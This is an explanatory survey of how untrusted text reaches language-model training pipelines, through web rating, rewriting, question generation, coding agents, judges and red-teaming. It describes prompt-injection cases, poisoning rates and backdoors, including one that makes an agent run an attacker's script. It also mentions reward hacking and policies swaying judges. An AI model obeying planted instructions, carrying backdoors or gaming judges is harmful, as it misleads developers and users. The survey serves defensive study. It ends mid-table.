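# Untrusted text in language-model pipelines for synthetic data, feedback and evaluation

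## Prompt injection, data poisoning and the point where they meet

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use such models to produce much of the material they train new ones on. A model may rephrase web pages, make up practice questions, grade answers or comment on drafts. In doing so, it often reads untrusted text, meaning text that someone outside the developer's control could have written or altered, such as a web page, a public code file or a user's message. That text can contain false claims or instructions written for a machine to follow.

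Attackers can use untrusted text against a model in use, through prompt injection, or a model in training, through data poisoning. The two attacks need different access and do different damage, but when one model's output becomes another's training data, a prompt injection against the first can poison the data used to train the second.

### One stream of text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far, and all its input is part of that text. Suppose a developer wants a model to fix a bug that a customer has reported. The developer's software appends the bug report *d* to a prompt *p* that describes the task, then gives the model the combined string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that nothing in this step stops the customer from writing instructions into *d*.

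Developers use role tags to label each part of the text in a chat model's context as the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, the output of a tool such as a web browser, or the model's own reasoning. Training is supposed to teach the model to act on the user's message and to treat a fetched web page only as information.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a given word. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on real conversations, placing a user's words inside tool tags. Across four open models, the classifier still gave those words a 76%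 to 88% probability of being user text, and gave the correct tool role no more than 20%. The models identified the speaker mainly from the style of the text, which an attacker can control.

This confusion also predicted behaviour. The researchers hid the same command in web pages, varied only the framing around it, and ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can use tools) send out a private file. The success rate was 2% when the classifier rated the command least like user text and 70% when it rated the command most like user text. The models they examined internally had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether the largest current models represent roles in the same way.

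SQL injection is a similar flaw in older software. A visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of a command before the visitor's input goes in, so the database never treats the input as a command. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws the parallel with prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the parallel is dangerous because it suggests that the same cure is on its way. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so there is no existing boundary to enforce. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes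 the difference to grammar, because natural language, unlike SQL, has none that a parser can use to separate code from data.

There is now a formal version of this point. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that no method can prevent every prompt injection in a model that encodes instructions and data in the same way and has no enforced separation between them. The proof combines three results:

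- The shared encoding does not let the model reliably recover where a piece of text came from.
- Untrusted text enters the computations that steer the model's behaviour, through attention, the mechanism by which each token's processing draws on other tokens.
- Training covers a finite number of phrasings, while the same instruction has infinitely many.

The theorem rules out perfection only for one family of designs, and it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Researchers have built other designs. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them), so that a word is encoded differently as data than as an instruction. Models with this change were better at ignoring stray instructions in their data. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, to process standing instructions, user text and their own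 output in parallel streams. Without any security training, they resisted injection better than single-stream versions trained on the same data. The single stream is therefore a design choice, which developers of mainstream models have kept.

### An attack on an output and an attack on the weights

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in its input as an instruction, though the text was placed there as data. It is indirect when the text arrives through a document or another third-party source. In David C's example, a recruitment tool uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. The model follows it, even though the candidate never had access to the tool. NIST notes that indirect injection often harms the model's own user, in this case the recruiter.

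An injection changes what the model writes only while the planted text is in its input. The model itself is unchanged when it reads the next CV, and a recruiter who spots the planted line can delete it and run the tool again.

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit the examples, so deleting the bad examples afterwards does not undo their effect. That effect can appear in conversations with people who never saw the poisoned text. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. If the poisoning happened during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web-scale text, repairing the model may mean training it again from scratch.

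Poisoning has usually been the harder attack, because the attacker needs some control over the training data. The real cases that NIST lists all involve systems that kept learning from the public. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, until it misclassified that family. The attackers needed no access to the companies' computers, because the systems trained on data from ordinary use.

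### Models that write and grade training data

Synthetic data brings that situation into the training of language models. It consists of training examples written or rewritten by a model, called the generator. Developers give the generator a seed, such as a document, a code snippet or a prompt, and ask for new examples based on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on refining models after pretraining, Lambert (2026) writes that leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance. Synthetic datasets have grown quickly, from roughly 10 million tokens in Alpaca in 2023 to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 in 2025.

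AI feedback consists of model-written scores, preferences or critiques that developers use to train a model. Much of its appeal is its low price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and one from a strong model less than a cent. Lambert adds that AI labels are more consistent than human labels but also more biased. That consistency helps attackers, because a phrase that influences the model's feedback once will probably do so again.

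A judge is a model that scores or compares outputs. In reinforcement learning, its scores can serve as the rewards that the policy, the model being trained, learns from. Developers also use judges to discard weak synthetic examples and to run evaluations.

A critic is a model that writes comments used to revise or grade an output. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known example, a model repeatedly checks a draft answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the final version goes into the training set.

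In all these roles, the output of one model shapes the weights of another. An injection that would have spoiled a single answer in a chatbot instead produces a training example or a reward, so the damage carries over into the trained model. The attacker needs access only to a text that the generator, judge or critic will read, not to the training set itself. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, used an injection in this way to plant poisoned examples in the training set of a safety classifier.

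### A web page and an exam

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a model to answer factual questions well, and has a generator write five exam questions, with answers, from each of a million web pages. One page is about household water filters. Near the bottom, someone has added a sentence addressed to AI systems, with a request to favour one manufacturer's filters and a false claim that these filters remove all lead from tap water.

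The generator may ignore the sentence and write five questions about activated carbon, flow rates and cartridge life, in which case the planted text has no effect.

The generator may instead follow the instruction and promote a manufacturer rather than test the reader on the page. All five questions might ask which filter a family should buy, each with the same answer marked correct, although the rest of the page gives no grounds for it. A different instruction could have produced questions about something other than water, or added a trigger phrase to each one. Anyone who can get a generator to follow their instructions can choose what it writes, within the limits of what the model can produce and will produce without refusing.

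In the remaining case, the generator repeats the claim in its output. It writes four ordinary questions and a fifth that asks whose filters remove all lead, and the answer key names the manufacturer. The generator has interpreted its instructions correctly, because the developer asked it to turn the statements on a page into questions and the claim was one of those statements.

The distinction between obeying an instruction and repeating a claim matters for every defence. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) count an injection as successful when the model treats the planted text as an instruction to follow instead of as data to process. By that standard, a claim the model repeats is not an injection. A generator that never obeyed instructions in its source material would still repeat false claims from it, because its job is to convey the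 source's content. Separating instructions from data more cleanly, as the experimental designs try to do, does not prevent this.

A model that obeys planted text gives the attacker more power than one that only carries it into the output, but obeying is also easier to notice. The output departs from the task, and checking the questions against the page may reveal the attack. Carrying the text passes on only what a faithful reader would, and the output looks like good work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model rephrased web documents containing planted text. Claims that one company was better than another survived in about two-thirds of the documents, while almost all strings of random characters disappeared, although the model was following its prompt in both cases.

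A single output, such as one question about lead, does not always show whether the generator obeyed the planted sentence or carried its claim. To find out, one can remove the address and the request from the sentence, leaving only the claim, and run the generator again. If the question still appears, the generator was carrying the claim. One outcome can also lead to the other. If the generator quotes the whole sentence in a question, it carries the instruction too, and a judge that later scores the question may obey it.

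### Five premises

The argument that an outsider can corrupt a model in this way has five premises:

1. The text gets in: it reaches a model that produces training data or feedback.
2. That model obeys it or carries it.
3. The result passes the filters between the model's output and the training run.
4. The developer trains on enough of it to matter.
5. Nobody notices in time.

The conclusion needs all five, and each can fail.

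Planting text in a crawled dataset is harder than the openness of the web suggests. Graf and colleagues estimate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities that a page accepts outside content, that a crawler captures it, and that data cleaning keeps it. In their analysis, text in automatically placed adverts never reaches the dataset, because it does not appear in the text that crawlers extract. Text in public comments rarely reaches it, but does so often enough to matter at the scale of the web.

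Models do not obey everything they read. In another of Ye and colleagues' experiments, a standard injection in a web page worked 0% to 2% of the time on all but one of the models tested. Forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised that to between 56% and 70%, so the low figures reflect the weakness of familiar attacks more than the models' resistance to injection. They also measure only whether a model obeys planted commands, and a model that refuses all of them may still pass on a planted claim.

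Filters can stop the result, but one that deleted every command would also ruin recipes and exam papers. Wang and colleagues note that some imperative sentences in data are harmless and need to stay, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. Catching a carried claim requires checking facts, because the claim contains no command.

These three premises concern one planted text at a time, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that one planted page in ten gets in, the generator follows or reproduces half of those, and the filters pass 80% of the results. Then 4% of planted pages become training examples, and the attacker must plant 25 pages, on average, for each example. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how modest improvements at several stages can multiply the number of pages an attacker must plant.

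The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the aim and on the developer's other training data. A false claim about water filters has to compete with every accurate page on the subject, while a backdoor tied to a rare phrase has little competition. Dilution also protects later models trained on a poisoned model's output. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that a poisoned model used as a generator usually produces quite clean data, because few of the developers' queries trigger the poisoned behaviour. Ordinary poisoning therefore seldom spreads to the next model, although the paper also presents an attack that does.

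The last premise is in tension with the fourth. Planting more text makes it more likely that enough gets through, but it also gives reviewers more to find, and one odd exam question may lead them to the rest. Microsoft noticed Tay's corruption within a day because the chatbot displayed it publicly. A backdoor avoids that kind of discovery because the model behaves normally in any test that lacks the trigger. Whether a discovery comes "in time" also depends on the cost of fixing the problem. A developer who finds the planted sentence before training only has to delete a page, but after release may have to retrain a model that people are already using.

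## Where training pipelines have models read outside text

To build a language model, developers select text, most of it from the web, pretrain the model on it, fine-tune it on example answers, improve it through reinforcement learning and test it before release. At every stage, other models may read text that outsiders wrote. The fullest public account comes from the chip company NVIDIA, which releases much of its training data along with its Nemotron models. Its report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a model with 550 billion parameters, covers most of the cases described below.

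### Rating and cleaning web pages

Pretraining usually starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many of those pages make poor training material, so developers use a small model, called a classifier, to score each page for quality, and they keep the pages that score well. The classifier learns from labelled examples, and a large language model can supply the labels.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the best-known case, FineWeb-Edu. Meta's Llama 3 70B read 460,000 pages picked at random from one crawl and scored each from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding a point for each criterion the page met. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 410,000 of those scores and used the other 50,000 to check it. They then ran the classifier over their 15-trillion-token web dataset and kept only pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. A test model trained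 on the selected pages scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33% for one trained on the unfiltered dataset.

Anyone who can publish a page, or add text to someone else's, can write what the rating model reads. But a single page has little effect, because Llama read only a sample and its score for any one page was one label among 410,000. The classifier that read the rest outputs only a number and can't follow instructions.

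FineWeb-Edu scores respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style raised their scores in all 26 subject areas it covered. Human annotators then rated pages selected for the largest score changes, and gave them an average of 0.77 points less than a language model did. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages. An author can improve a page's chances of selection by changing its tone, without any injection.

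*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu prompt for other languages and changes only the language information. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) moved away from the single score in *propella-1*, training small language models to label documents on 18 properties. They released more than three billion of these annotations. Because a language model reads every document, a page's author could influence the page's labels more directly, by including an instruction in its text.

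Models also clean web pages. To build a dataset of pages about programming, NVIDIA rendered the raw HTML with Lynx, a text-only browser, and had Microsoft's Phi-4 delete the boilerplate while keeping the code, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The resulting dataset has about 428 billion tokens. Ordinary extraction software removes menus and other clutter before any language model processes the text. In this pipeline Phi-4 removes the clutter, so it reads that text too, and its output becomes the training text.

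### Rewriting the web

Developers can get more training text from good pages by having a generator model rewrite them. They give the generator a page and a prompt, such as a request to turn the page into questions and answers, and add the result to the training set. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) credits the technique to Maini and colleagues, who introduced it as WRAP in their 2024 paper *Rephrasing the Web*. The megadocs researchers generated several rewrites of each page and trained on a mixture of rewrites and originals. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source collection averaged 1,243, so the generator condensed the text as well as rephrasing it.

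The prompt, generator and source pages all affect the quality of synthetic pretraining data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared combinations of the three by training a model from scratch on 21 billion tokens for each combination, and used the best to create FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

Commercial pipelines are larger. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA describes producing 2.1 trillion new tokens by applying five rewriting prompts to good but not top-rated pages from 110 crawls, dating from 2013 to 2025. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data for Arcee's model Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes this as one of the largest publicly documented efforts of its kind. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from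 a mix of 20 trillion.

Anyone who can write the pages that a rating model reads can also write the seeds, but here the generator's output becomes pretraining text. A claim on one page may appear in five forms, each looking like a separate document.

Filters that run on a model's output sometimes miss text they should remove. NVIDIA had a model translate pages from nine languages into English and then ran its quality classifiers on the translations. Some adverts and everyday conversations received high scores, although nobody had planted the adverts to deceive a classifier. NVIDIA noticed the problem only after it had begun training Nemotron 3 Nano. For the public release of the dataset, it ran another check with a language model, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens.

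A developer can also train on rewritten web pages without running a generator, by using another company's data. Filtered and synthetic web pages supplied about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's data, both natural and synthetic, makes up about 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train Motif 3, a model built partly for Korean. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), most of the web data came from NVIDIA, and the model was trained on the rewritten parts several times.

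### Questions, code and tasks

Generators also use documents to write exercises. For one set of science questions, NVIDIA selected about 14 million web documents and asked a large Qwen model, from Alibaba, to write a graduate-level question inspired by a passage. The question had to make sense without the passage. The same model then answered it in a separate step, seeing only the question. Text planted in a passage can therefore influence the answer only through the question. This restricts planted text more than most pipelines do, but the question can still contain a false premise.

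A second version of the same dataset lacks that separation because it joins a piece of the original document to short question-and-answer pairs about it. Planted text can therefore enter training both verbatim and through the generator's output.

Factual questions are the most direct case. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes extracting informative, factual statements from Wikipedia articles and having a Qwen model turn each one into a question. Adding these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from about 40% to 50%. The method would presumably teach planted claims just as effectively as facts.

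Code repositories, where programmers keep their projects, are another large source of seeds. Anyone with an account can publish one on GitHub, the main host. NVIDIA had a Qwen model rewrite all the Python files in its collection and translate them into C++. NVIDIA also used newly collected source code to generate questions, lessons and code reviews. One file could therefore lead to several training documents. Automatic checks on the rewritten Python looked for syntax errors and poor style, so they would not catch a misleading comment. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deriving similar material, including tests, commit messages (short notes explaining a change) and task descriptions, from code that includes public repositories.

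For coding agents, the seeds include bug reports. NVIDIA gave two models real GitHub issues from public datasets, let them work in the affected repositories, and recorded their steps as training examples. The models therefore read text written by whoever wrote the issues and the files they opened. A filter then removed recordings that contained forbidden commands or showed poor work, such as editing files in circles or never running a test. None of the checks that NVIDIA lists examined the issue for planted instructions.

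Search agents read the most varied text. Some of NVIDIA's examples come from models that used a live search engine. Others come from OpenResearcher, a public dataset in which a model searched an offline collection of 15 million web documents. NVIDIA kept about 21,700 of the dataset's more than 97,000 recorded searches, choosing them by licence. The student model learns from the whole sequence of searches, including the decision about which page to trust.

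### Conversations with users

After pretraining, developers need realistic requests, which they get from users. For its chat data, NVIDIA took opening prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and LMArena, a website where visitors compare models. A separate model, GLM-5, wrote several answers to each prompt, and a judge chose the best. GLM-5 also wrote the user's later messages to make the conversations longer.

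The model is supposed to follow a user's prompt, unlike the text of a web page. A user's request for a poem in praise of a company is therefore not prompt injection, even if the poem ends up in a training set and does some damage there. Prompt injection becomes possible when a user pastes an email or a web page into the chat, because the pasted text reaches the generator inside a legitimate request. Coding sessions contain even more outside text, since the model may read whole repositories.

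OpenAI and Anthropic both train on some conversations with their models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may use interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, subject to users' settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from users who report feedback or otherwise allow their data to be used, as well as data from employees' use of internal models. Neither company says whether a generator rewrites the conversations or a judge scores them before training.

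### Scores and critiques

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, used a judge model as well as a critic. As Lambert explains, the judge read a prompt, two answers and some written principles, and chose the better answer. Those choices were then used as preference data for reinforcement learning. For UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, GPT-4 scored several models' answers to a wide range of chat prompts.

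Judges now do more than choose between two answers. NVIDIA's judge for chat reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about them, then scores each response and ranks the two. Only its overall scores serve as rewards. NVIDIA built it on its largest model because, as policies improved, their outputs increasingly exposed weaknesses in smaller judges. In the same pipeline, an open-weight OpenAI model checks solutions to mathematics and science problems, and its verdicts determine which solutions become training examples.

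Lambert describes two further uses. In the first, a model writes a rubric, or list of grading criteria, for each training prompt, and a judge grades attempts against it. One published prompt asks for 7 to 20 criteria. Text that altered the rubric would affect the grading of every attempt at that prompt, even if the judge never saw the text. In the second, the company Cursor had a judge read its coding model's work and insert a hint where it found a common bug. Cursor then trained the model to produce what it would have written with the hint in view.

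Outsiders' text usually reaches a judge model indirectly, through a user's prompt, a document in the prompt, or an answer that quotes such a document. Most of what the judge reads comes from the policy, and training rewards the policy for any text that raises its score, including text that sways the judge without improving the answer.

Some teacher models now also score outputs, as judges do. NVIDIA combined more than ten specialised models into one by having the student model write its own answers and the specialists, acting as teachers, score every token. A teacher that scores a step in a web search may also have the retrieved pages in its input.

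### Attacks and tests

Companies also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse, and can use them to train classifiers that block similar attempts. In a published method called Rapid Response, a generator first writes many variants of each new attack. This is the only stage where the developer can be sure that some of the outside text a model reads is hostile, because the text was collected for being hostile.

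It is hard to tell how much the leading companies do this. In September 2026, OpenAI described a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" for GPT-6 Astra. Remediation could mean retraining a classifier or the model, or something else.

Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, now relies heavily on other models. NVIDIA trained one of its specialised teachers to resist indirect prompt injection, using attacks that one of its own models had written against another model. The attacks were embedded in realistic documents, such as CVs and support tickets, and the teacher trained on the attacks that had worked.

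Models also write and grade safety tests. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used Petri, an automated system in which an auditor model invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour and a judge model scores the transcripts. They started it from 101 short scenario descriptions and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, so a weakness in that model could affect both the test and the score. The scenario descriptions need not come from outsiders, but the auditor and judge both read whatever the tested model writes. Developers can also draw on real use, as with Anthropic's Clio, in which models summarise user conversations and so read text written by users.

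Test results can influence what developers fix and whether they release a model. Even if a testing mistake doesn't change the model's weights, it may cause harm by hiding a problem that developers would otherwise have fixed.

### What the largest companies leave out

The two public summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic follow a form under the EU's AI Act. The form has questions about the type of synthetic data and the models that generated it, but none about what those models read.

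OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators, along with internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. It also lists purposes, including reasoning, coding, safety and evaluation. Anthropic lists only types of model, such as language models and speech-to-text models, and says some of its generators are not on the market. Both companies list Common Crawl as a source. They have the web pages, the conversations and the generators, but the summaries don't show whether or how they combine them. NVIDIA's pipelines are therefore evidence of common techniques, but they don't show how GPT-6 or Claude was made.

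### Degrees of exposure

These reading points do not all give an outsider the same opportunity. Three questions provide a rough grade, with one point for each yes:

- Can the author remain anonymous? An account under an invented name counts as a yes. Someone who can't be traced can try repeatedly at little risk.
- Does the model read raw text? Raw text still has its comments, menus and quoted material. Extraction removes some of the places where an attacker could hide something.
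- Does one input yield many outputs? If so, one successful attempt produces several training examples, which also makes a planted claim look better supported.

The first question matters because outsiders can change some sources much more easily than others. For NVIDIA's legal data, a Qwen model wrote questions from the US Code of Federal Regulations, which outsiders can't easily add text to. A very similar exercise took its seeds from Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit.

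By this measure, code repositories are more exposed than rewritten web pages. Both can have anonymous authors and yield many outputs, but web pages usually go through extraction first, whereas a generator that rewrites a source file receives the programmer's comments along with the code. Collected attacks also get three points when a generator produces more attacks from them.

The grade measures opportunity rather than the chance of success, because it leaves out the filters and the odds that the text arrives at all. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data for each crawled page that an attacker tries, including pages that turn out not to accept comments. The three points also aren't equally important. A developer would probably worry less about a fully traceable author with two points than about an anonymous one with a single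 point.

### Documents that begin with a model

Some 2026 pipelines use no outside documents as seeds. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a model would behave better later if it first learned that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task to earn a high score, was acceptable during training. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate ideas for documents on that theme and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about 56,000 of them, totalling some 200 million tokens. After training on these, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking much more favourably. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context.

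The pipeline gets one point on the three questions because a short brief leads to tens of thousands of documents. That point is misleading, because the pipeline involves no anonymous author or raw web page and so has no outsider's text to multiply. The definition should count the second and third questions only if an outsider could have written the input, which would make the grade here zero.

Documents written by a generator that reads no outside text can still carry outside influence, because the generator has learned from the web and what it learned can appear in anything it writes. One of Jose and Stastny's documents describes a real episode from 2016, in which an OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. That detail must have come from either the researchers' instructions or the generator's training. If it came from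 training, a record of the prompts would not show its source.

The earlier finding that poisoned generators usually write clean data holds only for behaviour that few prompts trigger. If a generator has learned a false belief about the subject of the documents, every prompt in the pipeline draws on that belief.

Some projects also trained on outside text alongside the synthetic documents. Jose and Stastny mixed theirs with an equal share of ordinary pretraining documents, and O'Brien and colleagues added 300 million tokens that their model had already seen in pretraining. Judging such a dataset requires knowing what the generator read while writing and what it had learned before, but the grade covers only what it read while writing.

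### The reading points compared

The table follows the order in which developers build a model. The last column gives the grade for a typical pipeline of each kind.

| Reading point | Who can write the text | Which model reads it | What it outputs | What the output controls | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating pages | Anyone who can publish or comment on a web page | A rating model, such as Llama 3 70B | A score or set of labels | The classifier, and so which pages enter pretraining | 1 |
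| Cleaning pages | The same | A cleaning model, such as Phi-4 | The page without its boilerplate | The wording of pretraining text | 2 |
| Rewriting pages | The same | A generator, such as Qwen3 | Several new versions of the page | Pretraining text, sometimes for several developers | 2 |
| Questions from documents | Web authors and Wikipedia editors | A generator | Questions and answers | Facts and reasoning that the model learns | 2 |
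| Code and bug reports | Anyone with an account on a code-hosting site | A generator or coding agent | Rewritten code, exercises, recorded work | Coding ability and habits | 3 |
| Web search | Web authors | A search agent | Recorded searches and answers | How the student searches and what it trusts | 2 |
| User conversations | Users, and authors of text they paste | A generator and a judge | A selected answer | Examples for fine-tuning | 2 |
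| AI feedback | The policy, and users through their prompts | A judge, critic or teacher | Scores, choices, rubrics or revisions | Rewards, and which examples survive | 2 with users' prompts |
| Collected attacks | Attackers | A generator | Variants of each attack | What a safety classifier blocks | 3 |
| Red-teaming and tests | The developer and the tested model; users, if their conversations are the source | An attacker, auditor or judge | Attacks, scenarios and scores | Safety training and release decisions | 0 with the developer's own scenarios |
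| Synthetic documents from a brief | The developer and its models | A generator | Thousands of documents | Beliefs and associations | 0, plus what the generator has learned |

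## How outside text gets into training corpora

Text planted on the web can corrupt a model only if it reaches the developer. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues used a method they named HalfLife to estimate how likely this is for text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites.

### Comments and adverts

HalfLife treats the chance of inclusion as a product:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

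The vertical bar means "given", so each term covers only pages that passed the previous steps.

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. A search of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl found signs of comment software on 3.4% of them.

To measure how often comments end up in extracted text without posting any on real sites, the researchers replaced genuine comments in the crawled copies with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived.

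Dolma 3's filters removed most of the remaining pages. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of them, a language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters kept 5.5%, so the result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

Pages with their original comments survived filtering at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the planted text made little difference. The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment survives probably depends mostly on the rest of the page. That would explain why survival did not improve significantly when the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages that are more likely to pass the filters.

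Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3, which make up 0.067% of that dataset. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. The estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated posting in ways that aren't visible in a saved page. It relies on one crawler and one set of filters, and the largest AI companies may use others.

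The relevant chance is higher than 0.13% for some models. For example, a model that rates pages before the filters run could encounter any comment that survives extraction. On these figures, comments survive on about 2.4% of the pages an attacker tries, although a rating model may read only a sample of pages.

For automatically placed adverts, the middle term of the formula is zero. The researchers examined more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills by running scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the scripts, most slots filled, but three-quarters showed the advert in a separate frame that extraction software can't read. About 6% contained readable text, all of it either Google's own topic suggestions or stray code. The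 finding doesn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers approve and put on the page themselves.

### Turning 0.13% into a number of pages

The best-known estimate is that an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus.

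Most of those pages have no comment section, and a script can skip them, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Many sites require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 23% accepted posts without one. An attacker who used only those would have to check about 820,000 pages to place the same number of comments, assuming these comments survive filtering as often as the others.

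Souly and colleagues tested a very simple backdoor, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, the trigger, and hundreds of random tokens. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

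Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, whereas a comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments would not be equivalent. A quality filter would probably reject a long run of random tokens, and rewriting removes nearly all such strings. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### What the poison did to models

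Graf and colleagues ran their own training experiments with text that a real commenter might write. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short exchanges favouring one side, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They measured the share of test exchanges in which the model gave a higher probability to the text favouring the attacker's choice than to the same text with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

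Models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, were pretrained with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. At the highest rate, scores rose by 19 to 21 points at every size. At the lowest rate, the smallest model's score rose by 3 points and the largest model's by 11.

Most of the effect disappeared after the models were fine-tuned on clean chat and safety examples, a step known as instruction tuning. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift. The two largest kept less than 15%, which was 2.6 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

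Those figures are for poisoned text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like a normal comment, the largest model showed no bias after tuning. Planted comments can shift a pretrained model's preferences, but there is only weak evidence that the shift reaches users. The models tested were also very small by current standards.

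Backdoors seem to last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text with poison mixed in, then trained them on clean data as agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it survived all the later training.

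The attack's success rate depended on the trigger. One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company. With that trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. With a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, the figure was about 10%.

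The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how some system behaves. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour worked on only 3% of prompts, even with the file-path trigger. Such prose is hard to filter out because it has no special format to search for.

Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but in Graf and colleagues' runs they lost more of the bias during tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations. The kind of behaviour may also matter, because ordinary chat training can affect how a model compares two companies but is unlikely to include the trigger.

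The table shows how many pages an attacker would have to try for each result, at 0.13% per page. It counts each comment as one poisoned document, which favours the attacker. The figure for company preference is a rough conversion from tokens to comments.

| Behaviour | Poisoned documents | Result | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|
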